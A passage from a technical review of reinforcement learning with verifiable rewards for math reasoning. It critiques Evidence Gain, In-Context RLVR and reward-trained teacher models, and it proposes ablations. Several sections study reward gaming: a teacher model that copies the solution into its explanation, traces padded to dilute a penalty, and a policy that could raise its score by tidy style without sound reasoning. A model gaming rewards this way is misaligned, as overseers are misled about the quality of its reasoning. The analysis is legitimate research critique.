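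Four human experts also scored 100 of the 1.5B model's solutions. Their ratings had correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 with DeepSeek-V3.2's, averaging 0.74, about as high as the correlations among the experts. The experts used the same rubric, so their agreement with DeepSeek-V3.2 shows that it applied the rubric much as people would, which matters because model judges have biases. It does not show that the rubric measures soundness. The researchers did not report how well Evidence Gain itself matched the human scores.

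The references give more reason to suspect that style strongly affects the score. All 100 are polished explanations by R1, so a tidy solution in the same style could make them easier to predict just by showing that style. The models under test had learned to write by imitating R1, and the judge comes from the same company. A crude measure of style, such as how often a solution contains "wait" or how closely its wording resembles R1's, would have been a useful control. Without one, it is unclear how much Evidence Gain adds beyond simple text statistics.

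Mei and colleagues did not directly compare sound and unsound solutions that reach correct answers. The case for Evidence Gain as a defence against lucky answers therefore rests largely on the assumption that unsound reasoning makes a worse demonstration.

### Whether demonstrations need to be right

Both papers that Mei and colleagues cite for this premise found that examples can work well even when their content is wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 language models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones lowered performance by no more than about five points. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source generally lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the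 format, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect.

Their averages hid large differences. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the result and found that, in one case, the model GPT-J was 80 points more accurate at detecting hate speech with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. Neither study involved worked solutions, so both provide only indirect evidence about mathematical reasoning.

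The other cited paper is about training on examples, not placing them in a prompt. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long reasoning traces, damaging the traces in different ways. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
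| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Draft deleted, polished solution kept | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure matters far more than its content. This partly supports the premise, because steps that follow from one another are part of what makes reasoning sound, and shuffling them erased the benefit. But training on traces full of false arithmetic still improved the model considerably. The last row also raises a problem for Mei and colleagues, whose references are polished solutions without their drafts. Training on such solutions made the model worse than it was before. Li and colleagues infer that training traces need to show errors and dead ends being handled, but Mei and colleagues' judge would lower a solution's score for including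 them.

The closest test of the premise is an older paper, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote demonstrations with correct answers but invalid reasoning, which makes them artificial lucky answers. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

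The researchers put eight such examples in the prompt and tested four models on grade-school word problems.

| Model | Answers only | Invalid reasoning | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 39.5% | 48.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 51.5% | 54.5% |
| PaLM | 15.0% | 31.8% | 37.0% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% |

With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, the invalid examples gave almost three quarters of the benefit of valid ones. When the model reached the right answer, its own reasoning was nearly always valid, even though the reasoning in the examples was not. The relevance and order of the steps mattered much more than their validity. Examples whose steps had nothing to do with their questions lowered accuracy to 11.0%, below the result with no reasoning.

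Validity still made a difference of nine points for that model, which supports a weak version of the premise. The difference shrank to three points for its successor and disappeared for Flan-PaLM, which Google had already trained on worked solutions to such problems. Wang, Min and colleagues suggest that the more a model knows about a task, the less it depends on what the examples contain. This is a concern for Evidence Gain because models usually know a lot of mathematics before developers train them with RLVR.

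### When good demonstrations do harm

The premise also has trouble in the other direction, since a correct demonstration can make a model perform worse. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, separate an example's correctness from its usefulness. An example is correct if its answer is the right one for its question. Its usefulness is the amount by which it lowers the model's error rate,

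$$\text{usefulness of example } i = \text{error without } i - \text{error with } i$$

where the other examples stay the same. A correct example can have negative usefulness. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to the example problems, such as the weight of some marbles when the question asks only how many there are. The worked steps and answers stayed correct, but such examples could substantially reduce accuracy, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

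A model picks up from examples both a method and an expectation about what kind of question will follow, and this expectation can mislead it when the real questions are different. An example's usefulness therefore depends on the questions that follow it. For Evidence Gain, those are the reference questions, so changing them could change which solutions score well.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five reasoning models high-quality R1 traces for problems similar to the one in the test. Every model did worse than with no example, including the 7B model trained to imitate R1, which Mei and colleagues also used. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. The models sometimes treated the new problem as if it were the example and copied the example's steps. In other cases they failed to apply a method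 that would have worked.

Yet the same 7B model had positive Evidence Gain at every quality level. The two results are compatible because predicting someone else's solution is different from finding one's own. Most of the words in a worked solution are routine, and a demonstration can make them easier to predict without helping the model find the one hard step. The demonstrations also differed, because one study used R1's traces and the other used the model's own solutions. Still, a high Evidence Gain doesn't show that a solution helps the model solve problems.

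### Why a small effect might be enough

Most of this is compatible with Evidence Gain, which only requires invalid demonstrations to be slightly less useful than valid ones. Accuracy can miss a slight difference, because an answer counts as right or wrong however close the model came to changing it. Log-probabilities reflect small shifts in every token, and averaging over 100 references makes small but consistent shifts easier to detect. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) examined probabilities as well as final predictions and concluded that models do use the labels in their examples, contrary to what earlier work had suggested.

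The best evidence for this reply comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*. They corrupted the reasoning in demonstrations, for instance by swapping plus and minus signs in word problems, but kept the final answers correct. With four or five examples in the prompt, this hardly affected accuracy, as in earlier studies. With 40, it cut accuracy by about half on word problems and questions about dates. Bad reasoning apparently had an effect even with a few examples, but one too weak to detect. In a case study, the probabilities of the model's own tokens also fluctuated more after corrupted examples than after correct ones.

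Evidence Gain, however, uses one demonstration at a time, and invalid reasoning should have the least effect in that setting. Swapped signs also produce plainly false equations, whereas many real lucky answers contain a single subtle gap. The disagreement is about how strongly Evidence Gain responds to soundness compared with style. It probably responds to soundness a little, but if it responds much more to style, a policy could raise its score more easily by writing neatly than by reasoning well.

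### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could measure the two effects separately by writing four correct-answer solutions to each question. Leah's chocolates would give the following set.

| | Tidy | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 | The same steps, with a false start and a "wait" |
| Unsound | Finds a difference of 10, adds 35, then subtracts an unexplained 6 | The same steps, with a false start and a "wait" |

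The four versions should be about equally long, and experts who do not know the Evidence Gain scores should confirm which are sound. Comparing the rows gives the effect of soundness, and the columns the effect of style. The most informative comparison is between the hesitant sound solution and the tidy unsound one. If the tidy unsound version usually scores higher, Evidence Gain rewards presentation over reasoning.

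The test would be more convincing if it included real lucky answers, such as those that Mang and colleagues' annotators identified, as well as artificial ones, because invented errors may be easier to detect. The researchers should also repeat the scoring with references in another style, such as terse solutions by people or R1's unedited drafts. If the score depends on soundness, the sound solutions should stay ahead whichever references the researchers use.

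This would not be expensive. Scoring 800 solutions to 200 questions would take a little over five hours at the speed Mei and colleagues report. Most of the cost would be the experts' time.

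## In-Context RLVR, which trains with a worked example in the prompt

Evidence Gain measures how much the model's solution helps when placed before a reference problem, but it takes too long to calculate for every rollout. In In-Context RLVR, Mei and colleagues reverse the order. They place a reference problem and its solution before the question the model is about to attempt, then train as usual. They say this gives more weight to solutions with high Evidence Gain without calculating it. Their models improved, but the mathematical argument is less convincing, and the examples may have helped for a simpler reason.

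### The procedure

Mei and colleagues split about 30,000 mathematics problems, keeping 28,000 for training and sending the other 2,000 to DeepSeek-R1. They retained the roughly 1,200 solutions with correct answers and, as before, used only R1's polished explanations. This gave them 1,082 demonstrations, plus 100 more for measuring Evidence Gain later. The work took about an hour and cost about $50.

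During training, the model writes eight rollouts for each question. Six of the prompts begin with a demonstration, drawn at random separately for each rollout, and the other two contain only the question. If the question is to simplify 16/64, for example, one prompt might begin with a demonstration about a pair of dice and another with one about the area of a triangle. The outcome reward is unchanged, and the algorithm compares all eight rollouts. Mei and colleagues include the two plain rollouts to keep the rewards within a group varied. At test time, the model gets no demonstration.

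They applied In-Context RLVR to the same 1.5B and 7B models as before. The main experiments use IC-DAPO, which combines In-Context RLVR with DAPO, the variant of GRPO from Wen and colleagues' study.

### How a prompt can act like a reward

Every correct rollout in a group gets the same advantage, so any preference among them must come from how often the model writes each kind. If demonstrations make one kind of solution twice as likely, training reinforces it twice as often.

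Let $\pi(r \mid q)$ be the probability that the model writes solution $r$ to question $q$ without a demonstration. Let $\pi(r \mid e, q)$ be the probability after a demonstration $e$, which consists of a question $e_q$ and its solution $e_r$. With $R(q,r)$ as the outcome reward, the average reward during In-Context RLVR is

$$J_{\mathrm{IC}} = \mathbb{E}_q\, \mathbb{E}_e \sum_r \pi(r \mid e, q)\, R(q,r)$$

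where $\mathbb{E}_q$ averages over training questions, $\mathbb{E}_e$ averages over demonstrations and the sum runs over every possible solution. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi(r \mid q)$ gives

$$J_{\mathrm{IC}} = \mathbb{E}_q\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\left[R(q,r)\, w(q,r)\right] \qquad w(q,r) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\frac{\pi(r \mid e, q)}{\pi(r \mid q)}\right]$$

The model now generates the solutions $r$ without a demonstration in the prompt, and each solution's reward is multiplied by a weight $w$. The weight is above 1 for solutions that demonstrations make more likely and below 1 for the rest.

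So far this is only algebra, and it would hold equally well if the prompt began with a recipe for soup. The substantial claim is that $w$ measures how good a demonstration the solution itself would make. Mei and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of one thing given another to the probability the other way round:

$$\pi(r \mid e_q, e_r, q) = \pi(r \mid e_q, q)\, \frac{\pi(e_r \mid q, r, e_q)}{\pi(e_r \mid q, e_q)}$$

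The left side is the probability of the model's solution after a full demonstration. The first factor on the right is that solution's probability after only the demonstration's question. The fraction measures how much more likely the demonstration's solution becomes when the model's solution comes before it.

They then assume that a question without its solution has no effect on how the model solves a different question. Reading a quadratic equation, for instance, should not help anyone to integrate a sine. Under this assumption, $\pi(r \mid e_q, q)$ equals $\pi(r \mid q)$ and $\pi(e_r \mid q, e_q)$ equals $\pi(e_r \mid e_q)$, so

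$$\frac{\pi(r \mid e, q)}{\pi(r \mid q)} = \frac{\pi(e_r \mid q, r, e_q)}{\pi(e_r \mid e_q)} = \exp(\Delta_e)$$

Here $\Delta_e$ is the rise in the log-probability of one reference solution, which Evidence Gain averages. If a demonstration makes a solution more likely, the solution makes the demonstration more likely by the same factor. Averaging over demonstrations gives $w = \mathbb{E}_e[\exp(\Delta_e)]$.

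This is close to $\exp(\Delta)$, where $\Delta = \mathbb{E}_e[\Delta_e]$ is the Evidence Gain, but the expectation and the exponential are applied in a different order. The invented gains from the previous section show the effect of this order.

| Solution to 16/64 | Gains on three references | Evidence Gain $\Delta$ | $\exp(\Delta)$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by 16 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 148 | 202 |
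| Crosses out the sixes | 2, −1, 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

With these numbers, a correct answer reached by dividing would count 40 times as much as one reached by crossing out digits. The weight is never below $\exp(\Delta)$, because an average of exponentials leans towards the largest gains. Mei and colleagues show that when the gains differ little between references,

$$\log w \approx \Delta + \log\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_e[\Delta_e]\right)$$

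where $\mathrm{Var}_e$ is the variance across references. If this variance is about the same for every solution, the last term is a constant and $w$ is proportional to $\exp(\Delta)$. In a check on 1,100 solutions from the smaller model and 1,000 from the larger, $\log w$ and $\Delta$ had correlations of 0.86 and 0.82.

The approximation fails when a solution closely resembles one reference. A solution that gains 10 nats on one reference in 100 and nothing on the others has an Evidence Gain of only 0.1 but a weight of 221. One that gains 1 nat on every reference has an Evidence Gain of 1 but a weight of only 2.7. The exponential therefore partly undoes the protection of averaging over many references. The correlations suggest that such cases did not dominate in practice.

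### What training achieved

Mei and colleagues tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 61.8% |
| DAPO | 53.9% | 65.3% |
| CE-GPPO | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| IC-DAPO, demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.7% | 66.4% |
| IC-DAPO, demonstrations by R1 | 56.4% | 67.8% |

Demonstrations added 2.5 points to DAPO at both model sizes. They also raised plain GRPO from 50.3% to 52.6% on the smaller model. The smaller IC-DAPO model gained more than five points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but only 0.6 on the easier MATH-500. Each training step took about 4% longer.

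The lead over CE-GPPO, which changes GRPO's clipping rule, is much less certain. Mei and colleagues copied CE-GPPO's scores from its own paper and averaged two settings, so other differences in training could explain the gap of about half a point. They also report no repeated runs. The gain over DAPO is more convincing because it appears at both model sizes, and a similar gain appears with GRPO. However, both models descend from Qwen, the family in which even random rewards have raised scores.

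To see where the gains came from, the researchers ranked the test problems by the untrained model's accuracy and divided them into thirds.

| Model | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | DAPO | 98.3% | 90.1% | 23.1% |
| | IC-DAPO | 98.8% | 93.5% | 26.0% |
| 7B | DAPO | 98.6% | 97.8% | 39.2% |
| | IC-DAPO | 99.3% | 98.2% | 43.2% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that the gains concentrate on hard problems, citing relative improvements of 12.6% and 10.2%. They take this pattern as support for their theory because, they argue, flawed solutions with correct answers do the most harm on hard questions. In percentage points, however, the gains concentrate on hard problems only for the 7B model. The 1.5B model gained 2.9 points on hard problems and 3.4 on medium ones.

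Although training used only mathematics, IC-DAPO also beat DAPO on five tests of programming, instruction following and general knowledge. The margins ranged from 0.9 to 2.3 points across the two models. Practice with varied prompts may account for some of these gains outside mathematics.

The demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.1, which does not write a long draft before answering, covered the same 1,082 questions and also had correct answers. They produced about 70% of the gain at 1.5B and just under half at 7B. Mei and colleagues reason that poorer references make Evidence Gain a less accurate signal. But both trained models had learned to write by imitating R1, so R1's explanations may have worked better because they were more familiar.

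Every 100 steps, the researchers also scored the models' correct solutions to 100 training questions. Average Evidence Gain rose faster under IC-DAPO than under DAPO, and as it rose, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the solutions higher quality scores. The correlation between Evidence Gain and quality stayed near 0.4. The theory predicts these results, but simple imitation would also produce them. A model that reads an R1 explanation before most of its rollouts may start to write like R1, which would make R1's other explanations easier to predict. The references for this check covered different problems from the training demonstrations, but R1 wrote both.

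### Whether the weight equals the gain

The correlations between $\log w$ and $\Delta$ do not test the central identity, because Mei and colleagues calculated both numbers from the same gains. Neither number involves $\pi(r \mid e, q)$, the probability of a solution after a demonstration, which is what In-Context RLVR changes. A direct test, which would require no training, would measure how much each demonstration raises the probability of existing solutions and compare the result with $\exp(\Delta_e)$.

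Rearranging the identity shows what such a test would have to find:

$$\log \pi(e_r \mid e_q) + \log \pi(r \mid e, q) = \log \pi(r \mid q) + \log \pi(e_r \mid q, r, e_q)$$

The left side is the log-probability of the two solutions when the demonstration comes first, and the right side is their log-probability when the model's solution comes first. By Bayes' rule, the two sides are equal if all the probabilities come from one joint distribution that ignores order. But the two orders are different texts to a language model, and nothing in its training forces the two sides to match.

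Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related property. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and predicts a later one. If order does not matter, generating the flips in between should not change that prediction on average, because generated flips add no information. Most models roughly passed this test when they generated 25 flips, but departures became more frequent with 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

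Their models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old, and their data were far simpler than mathematical solutions. An approximate identity might also be good enough for training. But a solution can be thousands of tokens long, so small discrepancies at each token can add up to a large one.

Mei and colleagues tested the assumption that a bare question has no effect. They placed 100 unrelated questions before each of 100 solved ones, and the log-probability of the solutions changed by 3.84% on average. They call this negligible, but a small percentage change in log-probability can mean a large change in probability. The following calculations are not in their paper. For a solution with a log-probability of −500 nats, 3.84% is 19 nats, a factor of about 200 million. Even at −100 nats, the factor would be 46. The shift would be harmless if it were the same for every solution to a question, because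 their relative weights would stay the same, but an average doesn't show whether it is.

The definition of $w$ leads to a sharper test. The probabilities of all possible solutions add up to 1 with or without a demonstration, so the weight must average exactly 1 over the solutions that the unprompted model writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}[w(q,r)] = \mathbb{E}_e \sum_r \pi(r \mid e, q) = 1$$

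The invented gains in the first table break this rule. The model divided by 16 in three of the eight rollouts in the original example, and a weight of 202 for each of those three would bring the group's average to at least 76.

If Mei and colleagues' identity holds, the rule also limits the gains they could have measured. In the validation experiment, 16,910 of their 7B model's 24,000 solutions were correct, or about 70%. Even if every wrong solution had a weight of zero, the correct ones could have an average weight of at most 1/0.705, or 1.42. Since $\exp(\Delta)$ never exceeds $w$, the mean Evidence Gain of the correct solutions could be at most $\log 1.42$, about 0.35 nats. Spread over a 300-token reference, that gain would raise each token's probability by about 0.1%. For the 1.5B model, which was right 51% of the time, the limit is 0.67 nats.

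The limit is therefore lower for the larger model, yet its measured gains were much higher, and positive at every quality score. Mei and colleagues explain that the 7B model can extract useful information from any reasoning trace, but this contradicts their own identity. If $w$ averages 1, Evidence Gain cannot average more than zero over all solutions, right and wrong, so wrong solutions must do harm if correct ones help.

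The realistic limit is even tighter, because the average weight of correct solutions equals the model's accuracy with demonstrations divided by its accuracy without them. If demonstrations raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, the mean Evidence Gain of correct solutions could be at most 0.07 nats. If they lowered accuracy, the mean would have to be negative. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues found that this same 7B model did worse after reading a solved example. They used other questions and longer examples, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But if examples make a model less accurate and its correct solutions still have positive Evidence Gain, the identity fails for that model.

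### From the prompted model to the unprompted one

Suppose the identity were exact. In-Context RLVR would still differ from ordinary training with adjusted rewards, because a reward normally stays fixed while the policy changes, whereas $w$ depends on the policy. Under the identity, an update that makes a prompted solution more likely has two parts:

$$\nabla \log \pi(r \mid e, q) = \nabla \log \pi(r \mid q) + \nabla \Delta_e$$

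The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change to the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest. The first part makes the solution more likely without a demonstration, which is what matters at test time. The second part strengthens the link between the solution and the demonstration. In the extreme case, a model could earn more reward during training by learning to use examples better, yet perform no better without them.

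The derivation also assumes that every rollout has a demonstration and that the algorithm maximises the plain average reward. In the experiments, however, a quarter of the rollouts had no demonstration, and DAPO divided each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

Improvement at test time is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee. The improvement isn't very surprising, since the prompted and unprompted models share all their weights and two rollouts in eight train the unprompted model directly. But other experiments suggest that the transfer can fail. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put examples before some of the training questions and reduced their frequency to zero by the end of training. On one puzzle task, the model scored 26% when trained without examples, 31% when half the questions had them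 at the start, and 23% when all of them did. Agashe and colleagues suggest that too many examples keep a model from learning to reason independently.

### Examples as help with hard questions

Unlike Mei and colleagues, Agashe and colleagues used examples to improve exploration, the discovery of solutions that the model would seldom find alone. This reason does not depend on the quality of correct solutions. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question when all eight rollouts are wrong. If a model solves a hard question in 2% of attempts, a group of eight has a 15% chance of including a success. If demonstrations raised the rate to 6% in six of the eight rollouts, that chance would rise to 34%, and the model could learn from the question more than twice as often.

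Across five puzzle tasks and two 3B models, training with examples beat ordinary GRPO in all ten comparisons, by 1.3 to 22.3 points. The models trained with examples also earned more reward early on, as one would expect if the examples helped them succeed. The most informative result was on Q, an unusual programming language for financial data, where the share of problems solved rose from 5.0% to 26.3%. The examples for Q contained only code, with no written reasoning, so the model could not have learned a well-explained derivation from them.

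Some results do not fit the exploration account. On the puzzle task from the previous experiment, examples lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 4.7% to 2.0%, yet training with them helped. With another training algorithm, RLOO, examples made the final model worse on two of the five tasks.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, used the set-up closest to that of Mei and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and placed a random solved problem before one rollout in eight. Before training, adding one example improved accuracy on their benchmarks and corrected more wrong answers than making the choice of words more random did. During training, the prompted rollout replaced an ordinary one only if its answer was correct. After training, average accuracy was 4.2 points higher than with GRPO for the 1.7B model and 2.2 points higher for the 8B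 model.

These gains are about as large as those of IC-DAPO, with a sixth as many prompted rollouts, though the comparison is loose because the models and data differ. Huang and colleagues also train the unprompted model more directly. Their update raises the probability of each prompted solution when the example is removed from the prompt, while IC-DAPO raises the probability with the example still there.

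Prompts can help even when they contain no solution. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, used five general instructions proposed by Claude models, such as looking for a symmetry that reduces the number of cases. Five of the eight rollouts each received one instruction, and the other three received only the question. An additional loss term trained the unprompted model to imitate the correct prompted rollouts. With Qwen3-1.7B, the method raised average accuracy by 5.0% relative to DAPO and improved accuracy on all five benchmarks. Most of the improvement may have come from the instructions, because the advantage over a version without the imitation term was smaller and less certain.

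There was no improvement with Qwen3-4B. Dilkes and colleagues connect this to a test they ran on the untrained models, in which giving the 4B model the instructions had not increased the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. A prompt that leads to no new solutions should not help exploration, so this failure supports the account as much as the success does.

Other papers build on the same idea. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) starts from a pool of short strategy prompts, such as splitting the problem into cases or studying small examples first. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has the model complete a weaker model's partial solution. This partial solution is not an ideal demonstration, but it can lead the model to new lines of reasoning. When a completion succeeds, the reward makes that line of reasoning more likely in future.

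Exploration could explain much of what Mei and colleagues observed, including the 7B model's larger gain on hard problems. It could also explain why R1's demonstrations worked better than V3.1's, if R1's led to more correct answers. The main evidence against it is that models trained to imitate R1 have often done worse with examples in the prompt. If that happened here, demonstrations would produce fewer successes overall. They could still produce successes on questions that the model otherwise never solves, which are the ones that matter most for exploration.

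Mei and colleagues could easily check this, since every training step produced rollouts with and without demonstrations on the same questions, but they do not report how often each kind succeeded. For now, exploration is the better-supported explanation, because it has worked with prompts to which Evidence Gain hardly applies. The idea that demonstrations select for sound reasoning depends on an identity that nobody has tested directly and that fits the measured gains poorly.

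### Runs that would separate the two explanations

The most useful ablation would apply the quality weighting without demonstrations in the prompt. A second run would keep the demonstrations but remove any extra successes.

| Run | Rollouts with a demonstration | Treatment of correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | None | Equal rewards |
| IC-DAPO | Six of eight | Equal rewards |
| Explicit weighting | None | Higher reward for higher Evidence Gain |
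| Matched successes | Six of eight | Equal rewards, with surplus successes dropped at random |

The last run would keep only as many correct rollouts per question as the model produces without demonstrations, so a question the model never solves without them would contribute nothing.

If quality weighting causes the improvement, explicit weighting should reproduce most of it, and matching the number of successes should reduce it only slightly. If exploration causes it, explicit weighting should have little effect, and the matched run should perform closer to DAPO. If the matched run keeps its gain but explicit weighting has no effect, that would suggest the model picked up something else from the demonstrations, such as R1's style.

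Mei and colleagues avoided explicit weighting because of the compute it needs and because exponential weights would make the rewards vary wildly. Replacing the exponentials with each correct rollout's rank within its group would solve the problem of varying rewards. The compute also looks manageable for one experiment on the 1.5B model. With ten references instead of a hundred, scoring should take about 2.4 seconds per solution at the speed they report. A thousand correct rollouts would then take about 40 minutes on one H800 processor, or 75 seconds if 32 of them shared the work. A DAPO step takes about 460 seconds on 32 processors.

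## Explanations scored by how much they help a student model

Developers can train a model to write useful explanations instead of borrowing them from a stronger model. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, does this with a model it calls a Reinforcement-Learned Teacher. The teacher receives a question and its solution and writes an explanation that connects the two. Its reward depends on how probable the solution is under a second model, the student, given the question and the explanation. Because the teacher starts from the solution, it can learn from problems it could never solve, where ordinary RLVR gives no signal.

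An explanation could score well simply by giving away the answer, because the explanation and the solution belong to the same question. Evidence Gain avoids this leak by using the solutions to other questions.

### Two parts of the teacher's reward

Let $q$ be the question, $s$ the solution and $t$ the explanation, with $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi_S$ for the student. One part of the reward, which we can call the solution score, is the log-probability of the solution's tokens after the explanation:

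$$r_{\text{sol}} = \mathrm{avg}_k \log \pi_S(s_k \mid q, t, s_{<k}) + \alpha \min_k \log \pi_S(s_k \mid q, t, s_{<k})$$

The other part is a penalty for surprising steps. At each token of the explanation, it compares the probabilities of the teacher, which has seen the solution, with those of the student, which has not:

$$r_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{avg}_j D_j + \alpha \max_j D_j \qquad D_j = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid q, s, t_{<j}) \parallel \pi_S(\cdot \mid q, t_{<j})\big)$$

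The full reward is $r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda r_{\text{KL}}$, with $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. The minimum and maximum terms ensure that one difficult token still affects the reward when the average covers many tokens.

One example is the car that drives out at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h, which averages 48 km/h. The calculation below uses invented numbers, treats the solution as a single token and leaves out the minimum and maximum.

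| Explanation | Probability of "48" | Solution score | Surprise penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each leg as 120 km, adds 2 hours and 3 hours, divides 240 by 5 | 95% | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| "The answer is 48 km/h." | 99% | −0.01 | 0.40 | −1.21 |
| Averages the speeds to get 50, then lowers it to 48 because the slow leg takes longer | 93% | −0.07 | 0.05 | −0.22 |

The bare answer scores higher than the full derivation on the solution score alone. The penalty reverses this because a student that has read only the question gives "48" a low probability. If the student gives it 5% and the teacher gives it 99%, the divergence at that word is about 2.9 nats. In the full derivation, "48" comes after 240 divided by 5, where the student would predict it anyway.

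The last explanation is unsound because nothing in it shows why the answer is 48 rather than 47 or 49. But it reads naturally and leads to the right number, so it scores almost as well as the derivation.

A long explanation also dilutes the penalty for a leak. If one word in 300 diverges by 3 nats and the rest hardly at all, the average is 0.01 and the maximum adds 0.03, so the leak lowers the reward by only 0.12.

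### What the students learned

The teacher began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained for 125 steps on just under 17,000 math and coding problems. It wrote 64 explanations for each problem during training. It then explained the same problems once more, and new students learned to imitate those explanations. For comparison, other students imitated edited traces by R1, which has 671 billion parameters, nearly 100 times as many as the teacher.

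| Student | Explanations | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| | Edited R1 traces | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| | 7B teacher | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| 32B | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
| | Edited R1 traces | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| | 7B teacher | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.2% |

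The averages make the lead over R1 look larger than it is. AIME 2024 has 30 questions and each student answered each one once, so one question is worth 3.3 points. For the 32B students, the whole lead is about six questions across the three tests. The lead was larger when the students trained on only 1,000 explanations, at 47.4% against 42.4% for the 7B students and 71.4% against 65.6% for the 32B students.

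Even a tie would be impressive for such a small teacher. However, the teacher was trained to imitate R1's traces before reinforcement learning, and the student that scored its explanations was also trained on those traces.

The ablations support both parts of the design. Without the surprise penalty, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation. When asked to explain a program that counts the sheets needed to print N pages double-sided, it reproduced the solution's text, including the code. Students trained on such explanations averaged 34.1%, worse than with no training. Dropping only the minimum and maximum lowered the average to 47.4%. The teacher then padded its traces with repeated steps, making them almost twice as long as R1's, because extra easy text makes a hard step count for less in an average.

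Cetin and colleagues also tested the reward directly. Before reinforcement learning, they had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. Rank and student performance correlated at over 0.89, so the reward evidently predicts well which explanations produce students that answer correctly. They did not score the explanations for soundness.

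### An earlier version that withheld the explanation

The idea of scoring an explanation by what a student model learns from it goes back at least to *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020). The teacher was typically a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and an explanation was a set of highlighted words. The student learned to predict the teacher's classifications, and the explanations were scored by how much they improved its accuracy on new reviews.

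The student received explanations during training but not at test time, because an explanation can encode the verdict. To check this safeguard, Pruthi and colleagues highlighted the first tenth of a review if the verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. A student given those highlights at test time could infer every verdict from their position. Without them at test time, one student trained on 1,000 reviews scored 82.8%, compared with 91.5% for a student that had no explanations.

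As a check on quality, the researchers randomly removed highlights from explanations written by people. The more they removed, the worse the student models did, with a correlation of −0.72. In a trial with 30 human students, those who saw random highlights did best, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Cetin and colleagues also withhold explanations in their final evaluation, where students face new problems. During training, however, they compute the reward with a student that sees the explanation, because retraining a student to score every explanation would take far too long. The surprise penalty therefore has to serve the purpose that withholding the explanation served for Pruthi and colleagues.

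### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

A model can also serve as its own student. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, have the policy write its reasoning $z$ and an answer, replace that answer with the reference answer $y^*$, and measure how probable the policy finds the replacement:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_t \pi(y^*_t \mid q, z, y^*_{<t}) \qquad \hat r = \mathrm{clip}(r - r', 0, 1)$$

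Here $r'$ is the same average without any reasoning. The method is meant for subjects where correct answers vary too much in wording for a program to check.

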